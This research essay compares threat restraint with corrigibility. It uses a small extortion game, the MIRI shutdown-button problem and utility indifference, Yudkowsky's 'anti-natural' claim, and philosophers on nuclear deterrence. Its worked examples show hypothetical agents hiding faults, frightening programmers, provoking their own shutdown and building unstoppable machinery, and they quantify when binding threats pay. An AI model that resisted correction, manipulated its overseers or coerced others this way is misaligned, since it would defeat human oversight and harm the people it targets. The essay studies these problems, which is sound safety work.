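# Is refusing to carry out threats anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning, as corrigibility is said to be?

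## The question and a small game to test it on

A threat is an announcement that you will harm someone unless they comply, when carrying it out would leave you worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) reserves the word for cases in which the speaker would clearly prefer not to do what he announces. By this definition, telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. A union also makes a threat when it promises a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour.

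AI safety researchers study threats because they expect AI systems to bargain with one another, and with people, on behalf of companies and governments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the forms of conflict that could arise between AI agents, and "cooperative dispositions" among the possible remedies. One such disposition is threat restraint, which means not carrying out threats after they have failed.

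A consequentialist agent, which chooses actions by their expected outcomes, may have a reason to drop a disposition against carrying out threats. If everyone knows that it never follows through, it loses whatever a believable threat would have gained. Some researchers make a similar argument about corrigibility, the disposition to let oneself be corrected or shut down without resisting or manipulating the people who do it. They call corrigibility anti-natural because competent reasoning towards goals tends to lead away from it, and so they expect corrigibility instilled by training to break down as the agent grows more capable. The question is whether refusing to carry out threats is anti-natural too.

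The answer matters most if training goes wrong in other respects. In 2022 researchers on AI conflict argued that developers might still shape how a misaligned system behaves in a conflict, even if they can't control what it wants. Suppose that during training a system acquires a goal its developers never intended, and from then on behaves well only because good behaviour scores well. Nobody can predict the goal, because many different goals would lead to the same good performance. It may be easier to predict how inclined the system will be towards conflict. If developers train two systems side by side and keep whichever scores higher, each gains when the other does badly, so the systems could develop a lasting desire to harm rivals, whatever else they come to want. Developers can remove that pressure by no longer rewarding the systems for outscoring each other, even if they don't know the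 systems' final goals.

The argument favours coarse changes to preferences over finer changes to how a system bargains, and one of its examples of a finer change is a bias towards caution about commitments. Threat restraint is uncomfortably close to that example. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, similarly hopes for fairly coarse control over a system's propensities where full alignment fails, but is openly uncertain about it.

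Corrigibility might be unusually hard to instil even if other dispositions are not, as Lukas Finnveden points out in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). He suggests that an AI's decision theory, a lack of spite, and some wish that humans do well by their own lights might be easier. He does not list refusing to carry out threats, and evidence about spite does not carry over to it, because an agent with no wish to hurt anyone can still find a threat useful. Finnveden also worries that fine-tuning may produce a shallow fix that covers only the kinds of case developers can test.

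A disposition that strong reasoning undoes would be a poor safeguard, since it would pass tests but fail in the conflict it was meant for. Competition between developers may also undo whatever dispositions they choose today, which Forethought's *The importance of AI character* treats as the core objection to shaping AI dispositions at all.

### Three dispositions and two kinds of threat

Not making threats, not carrying them out and not giving in to them are dispositions an agent can have independently of one another. An agent that never carries out a threat may still bluff, and the bluff will work on anyone who does not know about the restraint. An agent that refuses every demand may still be willing to make its own. The United States, for example, has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists but has relied for decades on the threat of nuclear retaliation. *Factors of extortion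 scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, uses the ransom policy to illustrate the value of being known not to give in.

The dispositions may also interfere with each other in training. Taylor asks when teaching a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive, by which she means inclined to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. If the effect is real, training a system never to give in could weaken its restraint about punishing.

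Threats also differ in their aim. A deterrent threat is meant to stop the other side from doing harm, while an extortionate one is meant to take something from it. Strategists, including Slantchev (2014) in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, draw a slightly different distinction between deterrence, which is meant to make the other side refrain from an act, and compellence, which is meant to make it perform one. Demanding that a thief return stolen goods is compellence, but few people would call it extortion.

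Whether a threat is deterrence or extortion depends on what you take to be the normal course of events. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls an act extortion when it would leave the victim worse off than some default unless the victim hands something over, and retaliation when it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act. The essay acknowledges that the default is vague. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion of anyone who would otherwise have walked past, but most people still find it legitimate because nearly everyone gains from living under it.

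### The game

Agent A demands 10 from agent B. B can pay or refuse, and if B refuses, A can carry out the threat or back down.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A never threatens | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens, B pays | +10 | −10 |
| A threatens, B refuses, A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens, B refuses, A carries out the threat | −5 | −30 |

The design is at least as old as a lecture Ellsberg gave in 1959, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener accepts or punishes. Recent experiments on language models use the same elements. The instructions for generating test scenarios in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) require the amount the threatener would have to pay to carry out the threat and the target's loss in dollars. In one scenario, an airline threatens to cancel a flight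 route.

Not making threats means stopping at the top row. B's disposition not to give in leads, after a threat, to one of the two bottom rows. Threat restraint determines which one, and it affects nothing else in the game unless B knows about it.

We can solve the game by starting from its last move. If B has refused, A gets 0 by backing down or −5 by carrying out the threat, so A does better to back down. B can predict this, and refuses because refusing will lose B nothing while paying will lose 10. A can predict the refusal, and so gains nothing by threatening. Ellsberg describes threats in general as having a "certain built-in implausibility" for this reason, and Schelling observes that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before the event or after it.

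### What binding oneself is worth

But A does have an incentive to bind itself to carrying out the threat. Schelling saw that losing the freedom to back down can be an advantage, and Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits him with pushing game theorists to take commitment and the order of moves seriously. A commitment binds an agent in advance to an act it may not want to perform when the time comes. A might sign a contract that fines it heavily for backing down, stake its reputation on following through, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat.

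If B knows that A is bound, refusing costs 30 and paying costs 10, so B pays. A gains 10 and the punishment never happens. The trouble is that some targets refuse anyway. They may have bound themselves first, or misunderstood the threat, or hold to a principle of never paying. Let q be the share of targets who refuse regardless. A bound threatener collects 10 from the rest and loses 5 on each of the refusers, so on average it gets

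10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q.

This is positive when q is below 2/3, so A can still profit from committing itself in advance even if six in ten targets stubbornly refuse.

If A loses 30 instead of 5 by carrying out the threat, the average becomes 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q, and the limit falls to 1/4. In general, a threat that gains A G when it works and loses A C when it fails is worth making while q is below G/(G + C). Schelling derived the same condition for a threat that may fail for any reason. He also pointed out its weak point, the assumption that the chance of failure does not depend on the size of the threat. If targets differ in how much punishment they will put up with, a larger threat will persuade more of them and q will fall.

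The harm to B does not appear in the formula. It must exceed 10, or nobody would pay, but beyond that it does not affect A's calculation. With the costlier punishment, A and B each lose 30, and the threat is still profitable when fewer than a quarter of targets refuse. This agrees with Slantchev's argument that a credible threat need not hurt the opponent more than it hurts the one who carries it out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists lopsided harm as a condition for extortion to work well. The two claims are compatible because a large loss to the threatener leaves the threat credible, as long as the binding holds, but lowers the refusal rate at which the threat stops being profitable.

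In that essay's example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Her limit is 1,000/1,500, the same 2/3. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and is certain to press it in reply, her cost rises to $2,500 and her limit drops to 2/7.

When half of the targets refuse, a bound A earns 2.5 on average, while the targets lose 20 on average, because half pay 10 and half suffer the punishment of 30.

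Schelling shows that a threatener can commit to a lottery, in which a refusal brings only some probability of punishment, instead of to certain punishment. In this game any probability above 1/3 is enough, because a one-in-three chance of losing 30 is as bad for B as paying 10 for sure. At a probability just above 1/3, A loses about 1.7 on average when B refuses, and the limit on q rises from 2/3 to about 6/7. So training that made an agent carry out its threats less often, say two times in five, would leave its threats effective and reduce what it expects to lose by making them. Restraint removes the threat only if it lowers the probability of punishment below one in three and targets know about it.

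The same arithmetic applies when A is defending itself instead of extorting. Suppose B can take 10 from A, and A threatens a punishment that would leave A worse off by 5 and B by 30. Once B has taken the 10, punishing would raise A's loss from 10 to 15, so A does better not to punish. If A is bound to punish and a share q of would-be takers go ahead anyway, A loses 15q on average, compared with 10 if it made no threat. The advantage of being bound is again 10 − 15q, so a known and general refusal to carry out threats deprives a defender of exactly as much as it does a blackmailer.

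Whether an agent can gain this advantage depends on how it chooses. Act-by-act choice means picking the best act in the situation one is now in. An agent that chooses this way will bind itself if it has the means and q is low enough, because signing the contract is the best act available before the demand goes out. If it can't bind itself, it will back down every time, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that targets might then ignore its threats. Policy choice means picking the best rule for all situations in advance and following it even when it requires an act that leaves the agent worse off. A policy chooser needs no contract. It compares the rule "carry out refused threats", worth 10 − 15q, with the rule "back down", worth 0. It may choose to carry out refused threats and follow through even when doing so means losing 5, as an updateless agent does by sticking to what it would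 have chosen on its earlier beliefs. The rule helps the agent only if targets can tell that the agent has adopted it.

The game is played once, but real threateners usually have later dealings. If punishing B today frightens later targets into paying, A recovers some of the 5. If A recovers all of it, A wants to punish anyway, and the threat becomes what Schelling calls a warning. A reputation for ruthlessness can also drive away trading partners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that the effect on reputation hurts the threatener more often than not, though a gang or a school bully may benefit from it.

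Schelling noticed another oddity about threats that have failed. After B refuses and before A punishes, both sides want the commitment undone, since the threat can no longer achieve anything and only the commitment would make A carry it out. Yet any escape route that B can see in advance makes the threat less believable from the start. A does best by backing down once B has refused, but A loses the 10 if B knows beforehand that A will back down.

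## The shutdown button: why corrigibility is called anti-natural

The claim that corrigibility is anti-natural grew out of a small technical problem. Developers want an AI system to do its job until somebody presses a shutdown button, and then to stop. For a simple program this takes a few lines of code. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what happens when the system is an expected-utility maximizer, which gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility. They also assumed that the system is clever enough to think of disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building another system without one.

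You might simply subtract points for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this. The agent would still gain by misleading people, so it would search for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition of deception happens to miss. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. What they wanted was an agent with no reason to resist in the first place, and they set five conditions for it:

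1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, or changes itself, only in ways that preserve the shutdown behaviour.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Condition 4 is there because stopping one system does little good if the machines it built keep running.

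### How many points for a shutdown?

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, a normal utility function scores the outcome. If they do, a shutdown function scores it instead, and in the simplest version it gives a fixed number of points for shutting down cleanly. The difficulty is choosing that number.

Suppose the agent expects 100 points from running normally, and the programmers will press the button with probability 1/2. The agent can hide a fault from them, which lowers the probability to 1/10, or frighten them, which raises it to 9/10. Either trick loses the agent 5 points of normal work, but only if it keeps running.

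| Points for a clean shutdown | Leave the button alone | Hide the fault | Frighten the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If a shutdown earns nothing, the agent gives up points to keep the button unpressed. If it earns 200, the agent gives up points to get itself shut down, and when it can't reach the button, its best method may be to do harm until somebody stops it. It leaves the button alone only if the shutdown reward is between 88.75 and 101.25. If manipulation uses up 1 point instead of 5, the range shrinks to 97.75–100.25. More capable agents can presumably manipulate people at the loss of fewer points, so the developers' margin for error shrinks as capability grows.

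A well-chosen number also doesn't stay right. If the number is 100 and a setback lowers the value of the agent's normal work to 60, the agent now gets 80 by leaving the button alone and 95.5 by frightening the programmers. If a windfall instead raises that value to 200, the agent does better by hiding the fault.

### Compensating the agent

Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors of *Corrigibility*, devised a technique called utility indifference that adjusts the number as circumstances change. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives its aim as joining two utility functions by a switch that the AI wants to keep, even if it can rewrite itself, and wants neither to prevent anyone from pressing nor to cause anyone to press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's shutdown score includes a correction that depends on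 its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here U_N is the normal utility function, U_S is the shutdown function and E is the average the agent expects. The correction adds what the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts what it expects from shutting down. In the example, whether or not anyone presses the button, leaving it alone is now worth 100 and either trick is worth 95. So the agent leaves the button alone, however small the loss from using a trick. Once somebody has pressed it, the agent can no longer change the correction, so it does best to shut down.

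That deals with conditions 1 and 5 and the tricks in the table, but it leaves condition 4 unmet. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that halts the machines on command takes a little longer to write, so normal work is worth 99 with it and 100 without it. The shutdown function gives 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going. With the safe software, the correction is 99 and a shutdown is worth 0 + 99 = 99. With the unsafe software, the correction is 1,100 and a shutdown is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent therefore writes the unsafe software, which is worth 1 more whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so however small the gain and however terrible the result of the failed shutdown, because the correction cancels out all the damage.

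Conditions 2 and 3 also fail, though less obviously. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own button on tails. The button would then go unpressed only if the coin landed heads, which is worth 10. Since the agent values a press at whatever it expects when the button isn't pressed, it values a press at 10 too, and building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might arrange to do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button. And if its programmers tended to shut it down after events it counted as good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

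Both failures happen because, before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like a normal maximizer that is certain nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might deal with the coin, but they considered the machinery a harder problem because the refund is central to the method. They also saw that conditions 4 and 5 conflict, which leaves open how much normal work an agent should give up to stay stoppable. If staying stoppable came before everything else, the agent might use all its resources to check and recheck its button. It is also unclear what shutting down would mean for a system that has half finished a building, since stopping the cranes at once could hurt people nearby.

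### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the four authors and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a much larger conclusion in 2022, writing that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning. He argued that an agent can't bring the coffee, or almost anything else it might be asked to bring, if it has been shut down. He cited MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down without trying to get shut down. He added that many lines of reasoning against corrigibility may appear only at high levels of intelligence, when it is too late to learn from them safely.

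Yudkowsky compares instilling corrigibility to teaching a false sum. Suppose a system has learned the general method of addition from training on sums, and you want it to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. You may be able to train in the exception for sums like the ones you tested. He expects the exception to break on new problems far from the training data, because the system's general method keeps producing 444. He thinks corrigibility is as hard to instill, because whatever made the system good at reaching goals already inclines it against shutdown.

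MIRI's researchers restated the argument in 2025 in a book's online supplement, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reprints the relevant parts. They write that solving hard problems means finding plans nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguard is one more obstacle. Developers can try to define situations in which the AI suspends this kind of thinking, but they say these exceptions are delicate. MIRI held workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, none of whom came up with a really good idea. The researchers concede that the world has put far less effort into the question than into string theory.

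Yudkowsky's claim combines three claims that can be tested separately, and the later cases in this report face the same three tests:

- Coherence: can a sensible utility function produce the behaviour?
- Convergence: does nearly every goal give an agent a reason against it?
- Fragility: does training install only a local patch, which better reasoning then overrides?

A desire to fill the world with titanium cubes is coherent. Nearly every other goal gives a reason against having it, since cubes use up resources, but an agent that already has the desire has every reason to keep it. If Yudkowsky is right, corrigibility is unusual because even an agent that has it has reasons to get rid of it.

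### Coherence

MIRI's failed search counts against corrigibility only if it covered the right utility functions. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) doubts that it did. He calls a preference consequentialist if it ranks courses of action by the state of the world after they are over, or long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. If an AI wants people to end up in control, its best plan may be to lock them somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and hand it over later. An AI that wants people to stay in control throughout would reject that plan and presumably let them correct it.

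Byrnes expects very capable AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting things to get done is the best way of getting ambitious things done. He sees no reason why it can't also have other kinds of preferences, as people do.

One reply is that this makes coherence too easy. If preferences may range over entire histories, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches its arm, for example, perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the history in which it does so and 0 to every other. So the test needs a standard for which utility functions count as sensible. A sensible function should state a goal that someone could write down before seeing the behaviour, and it should still give good results when a capable agent pursues it hard. Byrnes's "people stay in control throughout" might be such a goal, but nobody has written it down precisely,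 and his critics doubt that it would give good results if pursued that hard. Soares and colleagues had the freedom that Byrnes asks for, at least formally, and still did not fully solve the problem. Their utility functions depended on the agent's first action, what it observed and its last action, which together make up the complete history in their small model.

The usual argument that a capable agent must maximize expected utility is that it will otherwise lose money for nothing. For example, a restaurant customer who will pay a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, and another cent to swap it back, can repeat this all evening and get poorer with every swap. Byrnes objects that this assumes the customer cares which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting entertainment for his money.

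A 2025 proposal goes further by dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The idea is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers doing more work to doing less if it runs until Friday either way, but it has no preference between stopping on Monday and running until Friday. Philosophers call these preferences incomplete. Under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

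Suppose the agent expects 100 from a long run and 20 from a short one, and blocking the button lowers each figure by 5 but raises the chance of a long run from 1/2 to 9/10. An ordinary maximizer expects 60 if it leaves the button alone and 87 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. The agent with incomplete preferences ignores the change in probability. Blocking gives it 95 instead of 100 in a long run and 15 instead of 20 in a short one, so it doesn't block.

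An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might trade stopping on Monday with 10 units of work done for running until Friday, then trade that for stopping on Monday with 9 units done. It has no preference against either swap, but accepting both leaves it worse off than it began. With the rule, it refuses the second swap, and its preferences still have gaps. So an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking every option, but it must take account of what it has passed up, which someone who thinks only about the future would call irrelevant.

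An agent with these preferences won't sacrifice anything to change its chances of being shut down. The drawback is that it also won't sacrifice anything to keep its button working, which was the problem with the building machinery.

Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued about whether expected-utility theory is the right tool. One objected that it describes humans, states, companies and language models poorly, and that it ignores the limits on computation that real agents face. Another answered that it is still the best theory available, and that nobody throws out Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity isn't final. A third replied that we don't know where expected-utility theory fails, as physicists do for Newton's theory. This last point makes a failure to find a solution within the theory weaker evidence that none exists.

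Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutting down earns zero reward for ever, the agent has an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward, and the reward function wrongly scores some catastrophic states as good. An agent that adds up its rewards will not choose to stop. The result is a little limited because the set-up stipulates that tampering earns the most reward, though developers can't be sure that a real environment contains no such option.

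Nayebi's remedy is to score five things separately: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He then weights them so heavily in that order that the higher ones always win. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting for the human's decision earns +10 and acting without it earns −10, a difference of 20. By not waiting, the agent could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on reversibility and 2 on the task, which makes 19. So it waits. (Waiting leaves the switch usable, so there is nothing to gain on that score.)

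The weighted total is one number again, so a utility function that makes an agent defer does exist. It works because it rewards waiting itself, whatever the consequences, which is close to what Byrnes had in mind. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, and shows that if the system learns the five scores with small errors, the probability of a violation stays small. He describes what is left as the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases in training and generalizing from them, which Yudkowsky would say was the hard part all along.

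### Convergence

The 100 points in the table above could stand for coffee, titanium cubes or cured patients. If a shutdown is worth nothing, the agent would hide the fault in every case. The argument for convergence works the same way. An agent that wants cubes need not care about its own survival as such, but there will be more cubes if something that wants cubes goes on existing, and the agent is one such thing. By the same reasoning, it should keep others from changing its goal. Soares and colleagues hold that almost all expected-utility maximizers have this incentive, even those that know their programmers meant to give them a different goal.

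The argument is strong for agents with large, open-ended goals and weakens as goals get smaller. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds has little use for power or long-term survival. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds mainly that developers don't need to build AI systems with long-term consequentialist motivations that they would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. This applies especially to systems of intermediate capability, which might help with safety research before more powerful ones exist. Developers may not settle for AIs without long-term goals, though, because a company that wants an AI to run a ten-year project will want it to care how the project turns out.

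Another way to avoid instrumental convergence is to remove the competing goals. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who otherwise shares much of his colleagues' pessimism, proposed in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, that developers make corrigibility the AI's only goal. An AI whose only goal is to stay correctable has no coffee to bring, and so no reason of that kind to avoid being shut down. Harms admitted that essentially no empirical work has followed, with no benchmarks or training runs. The proposal also brings back the coherence problem, since somebody has to define what the single goal is.

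Even where convergence holds, it supplies a reason against corrigibility that other reasons can outweigh. In Nayebi's example, the agent could gain up to 19 points by not waiting, but it waits because not waiting would also lose it 20. Competition might still favour pure consequentialists over agents with mixed preferences, though Byrnes finds this argument weak. He expects one AI to pull far ahead of the rest, and thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. He notes that John von Neumann wasn't one, and that an AI equal to a million very fast copies of von Neumann could keep any rival from appearing. This reply does not help much if you expect many AI systems of similar strength instead.

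### Fragility

MIRI's researchers doubt that an AI trained to accept shutdown would still accept it after becoming much more capable, partly because nobody can test this beforehand. They compare the situation to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. In the town, the neighbours can still beat Bob up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that can't yet overpower its developers is in the same position. Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disagreed sharply about how much the behaviour of today's language models reveals about this question.

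The arithmetic comparison may not be a good one, although it makes fragility look almost inevitable. Answering 555 to 222 + 222 contradicts other things the system knows, such as that 200 + 200 is 400 and 22 + 22 is 44, but a preference for letting people correct it contradicts no fact. Yudkowsky himself drew this distinction in 2022, as a reason why good goals are hard to instil. Wrong predictions lead a system to correct its false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. By the same reasoning, nothing in the world will automatically wear away a corrigible goal once a system has it.

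The comparison fits some designs much better than others. Utility indifference produces an agent that acts as though nobody will ever press its button. This is in effect a false belief, and one would expect good reasoning to conflict with it. Preferences about conduct, like Nayebi's reward for waiting, involve no such mistake. If they are fragile, it must be because the agent's other goals work against them.

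Byrnes discusses this possibility as the internal competition argument, which holds that an agent with mixed preferences will reflect on them until the consequentialist ones suppress the rest. He thinks the argument is probably wrong, or at least overstated. People who make it often talk as though optimization were a force acting on the agent from outside, but the agent itself does the optimizing, by methods it is willing to use. They also tend to picture a non-consequentialist preference as a rule that the agent follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't look for loopholes in friendship, and may put all their intelligence into being a good friend.

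A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objected that an agent pursuing a constraint alongside other goals will always look for ways to achieve everything at once without breaking the constraint. The agent would see these as clever solutions, even if its developers did not. The friend seems reliable, the commenter argued, because friendship also involves caring about what happens to the other person. Disgust at picking up insects is a purer example of a constraint. You might happily get someone else to pick them up or build a machine to do it, and you might agree to have the disgust removed if it became a serious nuisance. Similarly, an AI averse to overriding people could build a successor without that aversion, whereas an AI that wants more human lives will want its successors to want them too.

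Byrnes answered that some preferences fall in between. An agent can want the world to keep a certain property at all times, such as people being in control. This preference is not only about the distant future, and it passes to successors as easily as a wish for more lives does. The commenter agreed that such goals would survive self-modification, but suspected that the versions with the fewest loopholes look most like goals about consequences. If so, the way to make corrigibility last is to make it something the agent wants for the world and not just a limit on its own conduct, which brings back the question of what exactly the agent should want.

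Byrnes is closer to the pessimists about the training process itself. If training keeps whichever models score highest, in the limit it may favour models that pursue a high score by any means. He thinks this argument points to something real and scary for the usual kind of reinforcement learning, where rewards depend on outward behaviour. He hopes for a different kind of reward function, modelled on whatever gives people compassion and respect for norms, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

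Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful. He describes corrigibility as a broad basin that training only has to reach. A roughly corrigible agent wants its developers to be able to fix it, so it will help them find its flaws, and each correction brings it closer to the centre. If he is right, early errors shrink. The argument depends on the agent wanting to be corrected in general, not only in the cases it met in training. The agent must also be willing to go to some trouble to stay correctable, and utility indifference does not make it so. And to become more corrigible, an imperfectly corrigible AI has to think about all the ways corrigibility could break, while its own version may be one that breaks.

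### How far each test stands

The claim that corrigibility conflicts with coherence has weakened since 2022. Nayebi's weighted scores and incomplete preferences both produce agents that accept shutdown, without requiring them to be confused about their situation. A narrower version of the claim remains, because nobody has shown how much an agent should sacrifice to stay correctable, or defined a goal like "people stay in control" precisely enough to trust a very capable agent with it.

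Convergence is the best supported of the three. For an agent with open-ended goals, the incentive to avoid shutdown follows from a few lines of arithmetic. The objections mostly concern whether anyone has to build such an agent, or whether another preference could outweigh the incentive.

There is the least evidence on fragility, although this test would decide whether training agents to be corrigible is any use. Theory shows that agents with large goals face constant pressure against the trained disposition, but not that this pressure must overcome it. The strength of the pressure depends largely on convergence, because a preference that few other goals work against faces little pressure.

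## Retaliation after deterrence has failed

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. But if a state has threatened to answer any nuclear attack with one of its own and an enemy attacks anyway, most goals the state could have seem to give it a reason not to carry out the threat. Retaliating can no longer prevent the attack, would kill millions of people who had no say in the matter, and might provoke another strike on whatever is left of the state.

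An enemy can work this out before attacking, so the state faces the credibility problem that Schelling described. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits Schelling and other conflict theorists with noticing that a deterrer may therefore gain from being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. A small country may keep a large one out by being disposed to resist any invasion, even if resisting is suicidal. A defender can also hand the decision to people known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine that fires automatically.

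Each of these methods takes the decision away from a calm, well-informed defender. Philosophers became interested in a state that keeps the decision and must rely only on its intention to retaliate.

### An intention nobody can simply adopt

Kavka imagines a nation, N, that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival superpower. N is confident that the threat will work if it intends to carry it out, and fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. But if the rival attacked anyway, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka admits that few real situations meet all these conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

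He argues that it is right for N to form the intention to retaliate and wrong for N to act on it. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it leads to. N wants to have the intention only because of its effect on the enemy, and may have no desire to carry it out. If the intention deters the enemy, N never has to decide whether to act on it.

Kavka's argument concerns moral rightness. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, distinguishes it from a paradox about rationality, in which forming an intention serves your ends but carrying it out would not. He thinks the difference doesn't matter when your ends are good and a great deal is at stake, because it would then be morally wrong to pursue them irrationally.

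N's leaders also face a practical problem, because they can pledge to retaliate but know that they would have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka holds that a rational agent's intentions depend on the reasons it thinks it has for acting, so the pledge can't produce a rational intention. At best it produces a disposition to retaliate that conflicts with the leaders' own judgement. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, reports a stronger argument, that a genuinely rational agent can't have senseless and destructive revenge among its ends.

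Kavka later posed a version of the problem without bombs in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). As David Gauthier (1994) retells it in *Assure and Threaten*, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions. He pays for the intention alone, so by eight o'clock you will already have the money or not.

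You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But at eight o'clock in the morning drinking will bring you only the illness, and you know tonight that you will see it that way. If you expect to decide sensibly then, you can't sincerely intend to drink, however hard you try, because you correctly predict that you won't.

You could get the money by giving up the choice of whether to take the toxin. In Gauthier's version, someone ties you to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepts this as proof of your intention, the million dollars is well worth an unpleasant night. Gauthier asks why a rational person should need the couch, when deciding to take the toxin would get the same money with less discomfort.

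Kavka concludes that N's leaders may have a duty to make themselves worse, since they can't form the intention to retaliate while they remain rational and good. They would have to put themselves through something like re-education, hoping to become people who value revenge above innocent lives. He compares them to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college so that his classmates' habits will rub off on him. By the same argument, a nation that is already vengeful may be wrong to reform itself, because it would lose the intention that protects it.

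### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier tried to dissolve the paradox by defending retaliation. He argued that adopting the intention to retaliate is rational if it gives the agent the best expected outcome, and that someone who accepts a policy of deterrence can't consistently reject the acts it requires. So on his view, if the threat fails, carrying it out is also rational, even though it leaves the agent worse off.

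In the game from the first section, A would punish a target that refused, and lose 5, under policy choice, because punishing was a good rule to adopt.

Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, and that each has to be judged on its own merits. He therefore sees no inconsistency in his approving of the first and condemning the second. He finds it sad that the act you should perform may cause the one you shouldn't.

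Lewis also considers a subtler argument on Gauthier's side. To give yourself an intention, you must presumably give yourself a desire that will move you to act on it. Retaliating then satisfies that desire, so it seems rational. Lewis replies that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because if the desire does not fit with the rest of what you want, acting on it does not serve your desires as a whole.

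Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, takes Lewis's side and argues that a deterrent policy requires only the intention to retaliate. If the policy succeeds, nobody retaliates, so retaliating can't be necessary to its success. Any retaliation that follows is an unwelcome side effect, and you can accept a policy with bad side effects without calling them good. Gauthier had written that a deterrer whose threat fails has a reason to carry it out, because the value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replies that her prospects may have depended on that willingness before, but he can't see why she should remain faithful to it now.

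The coconuts in his title come from an example about ignoring threats, which is a different disposition from carrying them out but raises the same difficulty. You and I are alone on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. You keep threatening to set off a bomb unless I do as you say, so I make myself someone who ignores threats. This is sensible, because once you know about it you have no reason to threaten me. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for me to refuse and die, because becoming a threat-ignorer was rational when I did it.

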